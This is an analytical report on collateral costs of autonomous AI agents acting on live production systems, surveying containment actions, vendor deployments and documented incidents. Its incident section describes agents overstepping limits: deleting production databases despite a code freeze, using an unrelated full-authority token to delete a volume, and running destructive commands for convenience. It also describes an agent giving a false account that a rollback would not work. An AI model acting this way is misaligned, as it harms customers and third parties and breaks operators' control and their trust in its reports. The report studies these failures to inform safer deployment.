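# Collateral costs of autonomous AI agents acting on live production systems

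## What agents can do to live systems, and what those actions cost

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person performing each step. Companies now let agents work on production systems, the live systems that customers and staff depend on. (Engineers try changes first on separate test or staging copies, where mistakes don't affect those users.) An agent with read access to a production system can look through its logs and settings. An agent with write access can change the system, for example by restarting a server, cutting a machine off from the network, locking an account, undoing a software release or deleting a database.

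The actions agents take to limit harm also cause harm. Isolating a server stops an intruder, but it also stops the server's work for customers. The disruption or loss that such an action causes is its collateral cost. A self-inflicted outage is one caused by a system's own operators, tools or agents rather than by an attacker or hardware fault. People who run computer systems have had to weigh limiting harm against disrupting service for decades. Agents now make that choice in seconds, sometimes in situations that no rule covers.

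### From an alert to an action

Monitoring software continuously measures a live system, tracking things such as memory use, error rates and failed logins. When a measurement crosses a set threshold, the software raises an alert, which traditionally went to an engineer. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a newer process at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. The alert triggers a notification, which a small program signs and passes to the AWS DevOps Agent. The agent looks for the cause in firewall logs, traffic records, routing tables and recent configuration changes, then presents a plan for a person to review. According to AWS, the plans include steps for resolving the incident, checking that the fix worked and reverting the change if necessary.

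Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also carry out the plan. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.) In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory has climbed to 94 per cent over two hours, finds no recent release that might explain it, and retrieves a record of an earlier incident in which a restart helped. It proposes a restart, an engineer clicks to approve, memory falls to 42 per cent and the agent marks the incident as resolved. The example makes the product look slightly better than it should, because a restart clears memory regardless of what filled it. The lower reading therefore does not confirm any diagnosis, and if the program leaks memory, the problem will recur and trigger another alert.

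Microsoft's Azure agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another, whereas a script would run the same command every time. Microsoft counts this as an advantage, but it also means that operators cannot list in advance what the agent will do and must instead limit what it can do. According to Microsoft, a new agent starts with read access only and must ask for an administrator's authorization if it concludes that a service needs a restart. Administrators can grant it write access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, the account-level container for a customer's resources. Within that grant, the agent can run nearly any command a person could type, but Microsoft blocks it from deleting anything and from using the store that holds passwords and keys.

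### What containment actions interrupt

A containment action stops harm from spreading. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that most security incidents require some form of containment, and suggest that organisations consider automating part of it.

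Isolating a host (any computer on a network) is among the bluntest of these actions. In Defender, Microsoft's security product, isolation cuts all of a machine's connections except the one to Defender itself, though administrators can choose to leave e-mail and chat working. This stops everything else the machine did over the network, which may include functions no one remembers. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, blocks traffic to every virtual machine on it. Defender can also "contain" a machine it does not manage by having the machines it does manage block its traffic. If the contained machine is the router that connects its neighbours to the rest of the network, they may lose their connections too.

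Locking an account shuts out its owner as well as any intruder. When Defender locks an account, it blocks several kinds of network login, ends remote sessions already under way and kills the processes running in them, so an employee whose login merely looked odd can lose unsaved work. Many accounts belong to programs rather than people, and locking one of those can stop a nightly backup or a billing run.

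Blocking traffic at a firewall is less precise than it sounds, because the rules interact with one another and with the layout of the network. In all three worked examples that AWS offers for its agent, a firewall problem cut off connectivity: a list of forbidden domains, a rule with the wrong priority, and traffic that took different routes out and back. A block that one agent adds to contain a threat can easily cause an incident that another agent has to handle. Taking a whole service offline avoids these interactions but interrupts every user at once.

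### What corrective actions interrupt

Corrective actions repair faults, and the lightest is a restart. The sample approval message in Microsoft's *Run Modes* includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, during which requests in progress may fail. A restart also erases anything the program held only in memory. A rollback returns a service to an earlier release. This undoes every change in the newer release, including security fixes, and the older program may be unable to read data that the newer one has already written.

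Patching replaces part of a program with a corrected version. It often requires a restart, and a patch can introduce faults of its own, so careful operators test it first. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) reports a claim by Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of the vendor NeuBird AI, that one of the world's largest technology companies used to need a week to roll out a patch and that an agent can do it in seconds. Some of that week was presumably spent on testing, and if an agent skips the tests, faults they would have caught can reach the live system.

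The most drastic repair is to delete an environment (the servers, settings and storage on which an application runs) and rebuild it. Nelson and colleagues list rebuilding and restoring from clean backups among the ordinary recovery operations, and they advise checking backups for corruption before using them. The service is down until the rebuild finishes, unless a second copy can take over. Data that existed only in the old environment is lost permanently. This risk arose at PocketOS, where an agent deleted production data.

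An agent's repair can also undo a security measure. In a demonstration that Microsoft published, a web application could not reach its database because someone had switched off public network access to it. With a person's approval, the agent switched the access back on and added a firewall rule. That was the right fix in the demonstration, but a real company's security team might have closed the access on purpose to contain a threat, and the same repair would then restore the service by reversing the containment.

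### The kinds of collateral cost

The most visible harm is lost service, which leaves customers unable to pay, log in or look anything up. Data loss ranges from one unsaved document to a deleted database, and a backup from last night won't include today's orders. An agent can also lock out some users while the service keeps running for everyone else. This is worst when those users include the administrators who would have to undo the action.

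Staff time is easy to overlook. After an agent needlessly isolates a machine, someone has to confirm that nothing was wrong, reconnect the machine, check that it works and explain the interruption to anyone who noticed. The people who do this work are already busy. According to Ramakrishnan, one NeuBird customer ran a 900-person Slack channel just to sort incidents.

An agent's actions can also harm third parties, people outside the organisation who had no say in the decision. A shop that takes cards through a payment company loses sales when that company isolates its own server. The line between the organisation and third parties is less clear when outsiders carry out the containment. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising internet and cloud providers to act automatically on their behalf against, for example, floods of hostile traffic. A provider that blocks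 too much will cut off legitimate visitors along with the attackers.

### Why the same action can be cheap or ruinous

The cost of a disruption depends heavily on how long it lasts, and the relationship isn't linear. A customer whose payment fails will probably try again a minute later, but after a day many will have gone elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues list duration as a factor in choosing a containment measure, and distinguish between an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one with a two-week limit, and a permanent solution. NIST's superseded 2012 guide, as summarized in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61 5*, already included both duration and the need to keep services available among six criteria for containment.

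A reversible action is one whose effects people can undo at a known cost within a known time. Microsoft says customers can reconnect an isolated device at any time, but this restores only the connection, not the orders that buyers abandoned while the device was offline. Reconnecting can also be difficult because isolated devices sometimes stop responding. Microsoft supplies a script to force their release, which is valid for one device and for three days. Devices that send all their traffic through a virtual private network cannot reach Defender's cloud service once isolated. Deletion without a backup is the extreme case, since no amount of time or money can reverse it.

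The third factor in how much harm an action does is how many other systems depend on its target. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything an action can disrupt if it goes wrong. Isolating the Hyper-V server or the router has a far larger blast radius than isolating an office laptop, although the commands may look much the same. Permissions give operators a rough way to limit the blast radius. Microsoft recommends starting an agent on a single resource, allows a resource group for production work, and reserves subscription-wide access for development and testing. But permissions limit only what the agent can change directly, and an agent with write access to one database can still stop every application that reads from it. Narrower actions help more directly. Nelson and colleagues give the example of restoring only the affected files instead of all of them.

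### Needless and missed actions

An agent can never be certain that an alert means what it seems to mean, so it can make two kinds of error. A needless action responds to a threat or fault that isn't there, so it does collateral harm for no benefit. A missed action is a failure to respond to a real threat or fault. Nelson and colleagues address both errors but give no formula for balancing them. They tell organisations to consider known false positives before declaring an incident, and to weigh the disruption of recovery work when deciding whether to begin it. They also warn that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access or reach other systems.

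If an agent demands stronger proof before isolating a machine, it will isolate fewer healthy machines but leave more hacked ones connected. Accepting weaker proof has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it usually takes time to collect, and an attack can do more damage in the meantime.

Microsoft claims that Defender's automatic isolation feature isolates a device only on verdicts held to 99 per cent precision. Precision is the share of actions taken that were correct, so on that claim about one isolation in a hundred is needless. The figure does not count attacks that the system failed to act on, so a system could reach it by acting only on the most blatant ones. In the case that Microsoft describes, at the direct-selling company QNET, full isolation came 128 seconds after the first detection. By Microsoft's timeline, the system spent 102 of those seconds correlating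 alerts and assessing the threat before it decided to isolate, and the isolation command took 12.

### A suspect payment server

Suppose that an agent watches over a company's payment server, the machine that handles customers' card payments. One evening the server starts sending data to an address it has never contacted before. An intruder may be copying card details. It may also be a new supplier's reporting tool, which someone installed that afternoon and forgot to announce. The agent has write access and can isolate the server. There are four possible outcomes:

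| | An intruder controls the server | The server is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isolates it | The theft stops, and so do payments | Payments stop for no reason (needless action) |
| The agent leaves it running | The theft goes on and may spread (missed action) | Business as usual |

The company loses sales in both columns if it isolates the server, even when isolation is the right decision. Isolation also helps less the later it happens, because it cannot undo the theft of card numbers already taken. The server can be reconnected quickly, but some of those sales are never recovered, and some belong to shops that had no part in the decision. Failing to isolate the server when necessary also harms outsiders, in this case the cardholders.

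The agent has other options. It could block only the unfamiliar address, which would disrupt less but fail if the intruder has a second route out. It could also gather evidence for another minute, or wake an engineer and wait for an answer, but any theft would continue in the meantime. The best choice depends on how likely the intrusion is and how large each loss would be.

### Where such agents are at work in late 2026

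Most public information about deployment comes from the companies selling the agents. In reliability engineering, Microsoft opened its Azure SRE Agent to all customers in March 2026. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent covered more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. AWS made its DevOps Agent available at the end of March, and Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026) reports the company's claim that incidents are resolved three to five times faster with the agent. A successor, AWS Ops Agent, followed in December, according to a machine-written MarketBeat news item, *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

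In a November press release in Business News This Week, the start-up ResolveAI claims that its on-call agent handles up to 80 per cent of paged alerts without escalating to a human. Closing an alert as harmless counts as handling it, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent changes a live system. ResolveAI first has the agent record what it would have done while engineers work as before, then hands over only the types of alert on which the agent did well. Microsoft similarly advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the patterns they always approve. This seems a sensible way to build trust on routine alerts, but it provides little evidence about the rare alert where the usual fix does damage.

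In security operations, where staff watch for and respond to attacks, Defender's automatic isolation covers only workstations so far, so it would not cover the payment server. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* reports a claim by another vendor, Blackpoint Cyber, that its agent contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average and acts only on high-confidence threats. AWS launched Continuum, a service for fixing software vulnerabilities, with selected pilot customers. People must approve its fixes at first, and customers can later let it apply defined fixes on its own, according to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security, launches two services*. In June, Katie Norton of the market-research firm IDC told TechTarget, in *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub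 troubles*, that agents which find, fix and verify vulnerabilities were "probably in the early adopter/early majority stage" across vendors.

Default settings partly determine how much freedom these agents have in practice. Microsoft recommends that a person approve each infrastructure change during production incidents and security alerts, yet a new incident response plan for its agent defaults to autonomous mode.

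## Incidents in which an AI agent damaged a live system

Most of the publicly known damage that AI agents have done to live systems has been deletions. In the best-documented cases, the agents were building or deploying software rather than responding to an alert, but they had the same kind of write access that incident response requires. In five of the six cases below, an agent certainly or very probably ran the damaging command. The sixth, the loss of a finished television season in Sweden, may not have involved an agent.

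### Replit, July 2025

In the summer of 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tried Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software from users' descriptions. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything in production. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

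Nobody has established what the agent was trying to fix. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty, and that it had run commands without permission. Press reports often treat such replies as admissions. A language model composes them from the conversation so far, which by that point includes an upset user asking what went wrong, and it has no separate record of what led to its earlier choice. The reply may happen to be correct, but it is generated text and not evidence of the agent's reasons. This agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, which was wrong, because Lemkin got the data back. (Fortune describes the recovery as manual. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the platform's own rollback function restored the data.)

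Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. No technical barrier kept an agent in development away from the live data, and the code freeze was only an instruction. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its rollback system. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Fortune does not report how long the data was missing.

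### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 AWS outage involving Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the report in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a live system, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The published accounts don't identify the fault that Kiro was supposed to fix, and they mention no lost data.

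In an unusually sharp public post, Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said an engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) that was broader than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. The Financial Times' sources, however, said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

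The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro carried out the deletion, and elsewhere called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The overly broad role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could have deleted it too. On whether an engineer would have, Amazon says only that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Everything the Financial Times reported about the agent's choice comes from unnamed people. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem that might settle the question, but the public has only the two sides' descriptions.

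Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access. This measure is consistent with both user error and a mistake by the agent, since a second engineer might catch an excessive permission or a bad plan, but The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. Amazon also has a commercial stake in which explanation is accepted, because it sells such agents to AWS customers, as GeekWire notes.

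The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that the event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then called the claim that a second event hit AWS "entirely false" in a public post, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. So a second event does seem to have happened, and the disagreement is over which part of the company it affected.

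### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. His first-hand account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), is the fullest of any of these incidents. It describes a chain of errors that began with an attempt to save five to ten dollars a month.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates or deletes resources to match a description of the infrastructure an application should have. It records what it has already created in a "state file". Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS, and to save money he added it to the setup that ran his course platform. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

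He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to remove only the duplicates, which were the only problem at that point. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform. It then said that it couldn't finish the job with AWS's command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and did not stop it.

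At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the command deleted the database, its automated snapshots, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his console. They restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

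Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform commands with automatic approval. He blames himself for the incident and now reviews every plan and runs every command himself. His account is more credible because it reflects badly on him. The agent's remark about a "cleaner and simpler" method deserves more attention than a later apology would, because the agent produced it before running the command and not in response to an accusation. Although the remark is still generated text, in it the agent compares two methods by convenience and doesn't mention what either might destroy.

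### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April an agent deleted the company's production database. Press accounts differ on what happened, and the best place to start is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the founder, Crane. A serious limitation is that Crane wrote it before he knew the outcome.

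The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch (login details that did not match what the system expected). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. A single request deleted the volume, which held the production database and its recent backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

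The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. His customers could work again, but every booking from those three months was missing. On the Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Railway recovered the data. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer is "back up with all their data" and that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up its own. Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption and manual work, much of it done by small rental firms that had no part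 in choosing the agent or the host.

Several retellings omit or misstate parts of the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the deletion and the missing bookings but not the recovery. Farrant reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post that is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were already working from the old backup. Java Companion's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes the agent's task as a database migration rather than a login problem in staging. The difference matters because a migration involves changing a database, whereas nobody expects work on a staging login problem to touch production data.

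Crane and Railway also disagree about token permissions. Crane writes that all of Railway's tokens carry full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Both agree that the deletion request ran immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, which the agent used, did not. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

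Customers could not have counted on the offsite copies. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent.

Crane treats the agent's written "confession" as proof. After the deletion, he asked the agent why it had acted, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to be skeptical of details from the chatbot. The guess is plausible, since the agent had been working in staging, but a model given the same evidence and question would probably write something similar whatever had led to the command.

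### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

In late July a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a website's database within ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives the technical details. The developer was reworking comparison pages and had connected the agent directly to the live database at Supabase, a hosting service. The agent had permission to study the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's schema (the structure of its tables).

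The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, a comparison command whose name sounds harmless. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database" in which it replays all earlier changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database to use as the shadow database. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's makers in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Prisma therefore wiped the live database, then rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of files.

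The reset affected all 22 tables. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with user accounts and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated files did not contain them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other copies restored part of the content, and the developer had to rebuild the rest. Few people were affected because this was a personal project. Neither Madden's account nor the developer's post, as Antipov relays it, gives the length of the downtime.

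The evidence is thinner here than for DataTalks.Club or PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is based on the Reddit post and two blogs. One blog dates the event to early August, although Antipov had reported it on 30 July. Madden's description of the mechanism makes the story believable. He also argues that such cases are failures of tools, not agents, in a post that promotes a new version of Prisma without a shadow database. He has a point about the design, because a careless person could have made the same mistake with the old one. Prisma's documentation warned against using one address for both databases, but the warning did not prevent the incident.

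### A Swedish television season, October 2026

The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported in October that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited material was gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

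The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed during the day. TV4 first spoke of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting AI agent" was involved. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its inquiry had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Outlets reported different denials because they covered different stages of this sequence. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes Lindqvist as calling the agent story untrue, while Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she did not go as far as ruling AI out. Her denial that an "independently acting" agent was involved would still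 allow for an employee having given an AI tool a bad instruction. TV4's final statement seems to exclude that too, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster has not made the details of its inquiry public.

Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Mastiff's backup failed, and the editors have to cut the season again from the surviving raw footage. The loss is not in doubt, but nobody has publicly identified the agent, its task or the command it ran, so a careful count of agent incidents would exclude this case for now.

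### Small faults and large losses

| Case | Original fault | What allowed the action | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unknown | No separation between development and production data | Live database deleted | Data recovered |
| Kiro | Not public | A role broader than intended; no second approval | One service interrupted in one region, for 13 hours according to the Financial Times' sources | Service restored |
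| DataTalks.Club | Duplicate cloud resources | Automatic approval of Terraform commands | Course platform down for about 24 hours | Full, from a snapshot held by AWS |
| PocketOS | Login mismatch in staging | An access token with full authority | Three months of bookings missing over a weekend | Full, from Railway's offsite copies |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schema problems on a personal site | Unrestricted access to the live database | 22 tables reset | Partial |
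| *The Challenge Sverige* | Unknown | Disputed | Finished edit of a season lost | Recut from raw footage |

Where the fault is known, it was minor compared with the damage. Duplicate resources at AWS would have cost Grigorev a little money until someone removed them, and the login mismatch at PocketOS blocked one task in an environment that no customer used. Neither fault was getting worse, so waiting would have done almost no harm, whereas waiting to act on the suspect payment server might let a thief take more card numbers. These incidents therefore offer little evidence about the hard choice between disruption and harm, because in each case with a known fault, doing nothing would have been better.

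It is harder to judge why the agents acted. An agent might know what an action would destroy but give the loss too little weight, not consider the loss at all, or be wrong about what the action would affect. The Kiro incident comes closest to the first explanation, because the Financial Times' sources say the agent judged deletion to be the best course, presumably against some alternative. But no public information shows whether it had established that customers were using the environment or how long a rebuild would take.

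The agents in the DataTalks.Club and Opus 5 cases appear to have acted out of ignorance. The agent that ran `terraform destroy` had been told to remove duplicates, but it used a file that listed something else. Checking the file's contents first would have revealed the database. In the Opus 5 case, the agent supplied a live address where the tool expected a disposable one. The PocketOS agent probably acted out of ignorance too, but it took a token from an unrelated file to delete something nobody had mentioned, which would have exceeded its authority even if the volume had belonged to staging. At Replit, the freeze had already ruled out the agent's action. If Masad's description is right, that agent may also have mistaken production data for development data.

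Claude Code warned Grigorev against sharing one setup between two sites, as an experienced engineer would, but later ran the command that caused the harm it had warned about. The agent could evidently recognize a risk and later fail to take it into account. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that an agent "has the goal and nothing else", and so doesn't ask whether an action is reversible or who depends on the system.

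If ignorance was the main problem, a better method of weighing harms against benefits would not have helped much by itself. An agent that believes it is deleting duplicates will expect the deletion to do almost no harm, so any sensible calculation will favor going ahead. The calculation would have to include the chance that the agent's belief is wrong. Suppose a deletion saves 20 minutes of work but wastes 1,000 hours of work if the target turns out to be production. The deletion is worthwhile only if the chance of that mistake is below one in 3,000, so a quick check of the target is almost always worth the time.

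The recoveries owed a good deal to luck. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* compares Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and finds that in all three the agent's instructions failed to stop it and a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. Neither Grigorev nor Crane knew, when the deletion happened, that his provider held another copy. Both deletions proved recoverable, but they were not reversible in a useful sense, because nobody could have said beforehand what undoing them would cost or how long it would take.

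### How collections find and code their cases

Several organisations collect incidents of this kind. Their totals could give a broader picture than individual cases, but the organisations differ a great deal in what they count.

The AI Incident Database works from published reports, which human editors summarise. Its text on Kiro, *Incident 1442* (2026), uses "reportedly" where needed and includes Amazon's denial. But the entry's machine-made classification gives "AI" as the main cause, so a researcher who counts incidents by that field takes one side of the dispute without saying so. The database also groups similar incidents as "variants" of the first one reported if they share its causes, harms and AI system, so repeated deletions of the same kind may not increase the number of incidents.

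The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories and describes them in AI-generated text. Its entries on three of the cases above overstate the loss. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* does not mention that Grigorev got his data back, and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also omits the recovery. This is probably because deletions get more news coverage than restorations.

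The monitor's entries also vary in how much they cover. One entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), describes a vendor's survey in which 80 per cent of companies using agents reported unexpected behaviour. Another, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases. Each counts as one entry, as does the deletion at PocketOS.

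Cyera's count draws on both collections, along with security news, research and practitioners' reports. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 records, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases relevant to companies and classed 188 of these as harm that an AI system caused in production without an attacker. The 188 is the most useful of the three figures here, but it needs caution. The three main categories total 218 incidents (59, 22 and 137), not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. The study's chart shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, but its text gives 65 and 19. They also present the disputed account of Kiro as fact, and include robotaxis that froze in traffic and a chatbot operator's exposed customer records, which have little to do with agents changing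 servers.

The operations company StackGen also searched almost 180,000 public records. Channel Dive reports that the company found at least nine documented cases since last year in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems. Cyera reported 65 deletions over a somewhat longer period. Both companies searched for roughly the same thing, so the sevenfold gap suggests that the totals depend heavily on definitions and on what each company accepts as documentation.

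With funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched for "scheming" in conversations with AI systems that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It defines scheming as acting against users' intentions, or covertly or deceptively. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, it found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts. (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives the number of transcripts as 18,000, which looks like a typo.) Much scheming does no damage to any live system, and the count may not include cases where an AI system wipes a database by mistake.

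METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller list of 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' wishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 18 cases from METR's own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models. The list therefore partly reflects which companies publish such cases, and it should not be read as a ranking of whose agents behave worst.

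Newer projects try to fix some of these defects. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), with 487 records, separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers only demonstrated. It also codes the credentials and tool access involved, which general databases do not record consistently. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) starts from 16,586 issues that users filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, rather than from news reports. This should turn up less dramatic failures than the news does, but only those that users reported.

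### What stays out of the record

A company has little reason to announce that its agent broke something. The Kiro outage became public because employees told a newspaper about it two months later. Individuals report such incidents more freely, but often where few people look. One user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, posted a *Critical Bug Report* on a vendor forum saying the agent had wiped a live database while trying to reset a password. The app had only a few active clients, and the post reads as a request for help from someone who did not expect publicity.

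Surveys suggest that such cases are common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. That figure depends on what each respondent counted as an incident, and many of the incidents were presumably minor. But if it is even roughly right, the public collections include only a tiny fraction of incidents.

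The missing cases probably also differ in kind from the recorded ones. None of the six incidents above involved a containment action. If an agent needlessly isolates a healthy server for two hours, the company loses some sales and an engineer loses an evening, but there is no emptied database or dramatic apology to report. The same is true of an unnecessary restart or account lock. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic cases. This is a serious gap for anyone estimating collateral cost, because frequent small disruptions could easily add up to more than the rare deletions.

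### Why the counts give no failure rate

The collections cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they include only some of the actions that went wrong and do not record how many actions agents took in total. Dividing the Centre's 698 incidents by 180,000 transcripts gives about 0.4 per cent, but this is only the share of scheming among conversations that people chose to post on X. Users post what surprises them, so agents that work without incident are left out.

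Trends have the same problem. The Centre found that credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over its six-month study period. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp jump from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. That is a reasonable explanation, but there are others. If companies used agents ten times as much while reports rose fivefold, each action became half as likely to lead to a report. Reporters and users had also learned by then that such stories attract attention, which may have led them to report more incidents.

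Vendors tend to publish how much work their agents do. Microsoft, for example, reports that its Azure agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents, but does not show in that figure how often the agent did harm. Engineers deleted production databases long before agents did, so comparing the two would require the amount of work and the number of harmful incidents for both groups. Amazon is one of the few organisations that could make that comparison, because it can see the changes its engineers make with and without AI tools. It has said that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI, but it gave no figures.

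## Outages caused by automated protection and repair before AI agents

Automated protection and repair caused large outages long before language models could run commands on servers. The companies responsible usually published post-mortems (reports on what failed and how they recovered), which explain the causes far better than most accounts of agent incidents. Some of these outages began with a needless action that better detection would have prevented. In others, better detection would not have helped, because the threat was real and the response to it broke something.

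### Threats and faults that were not there

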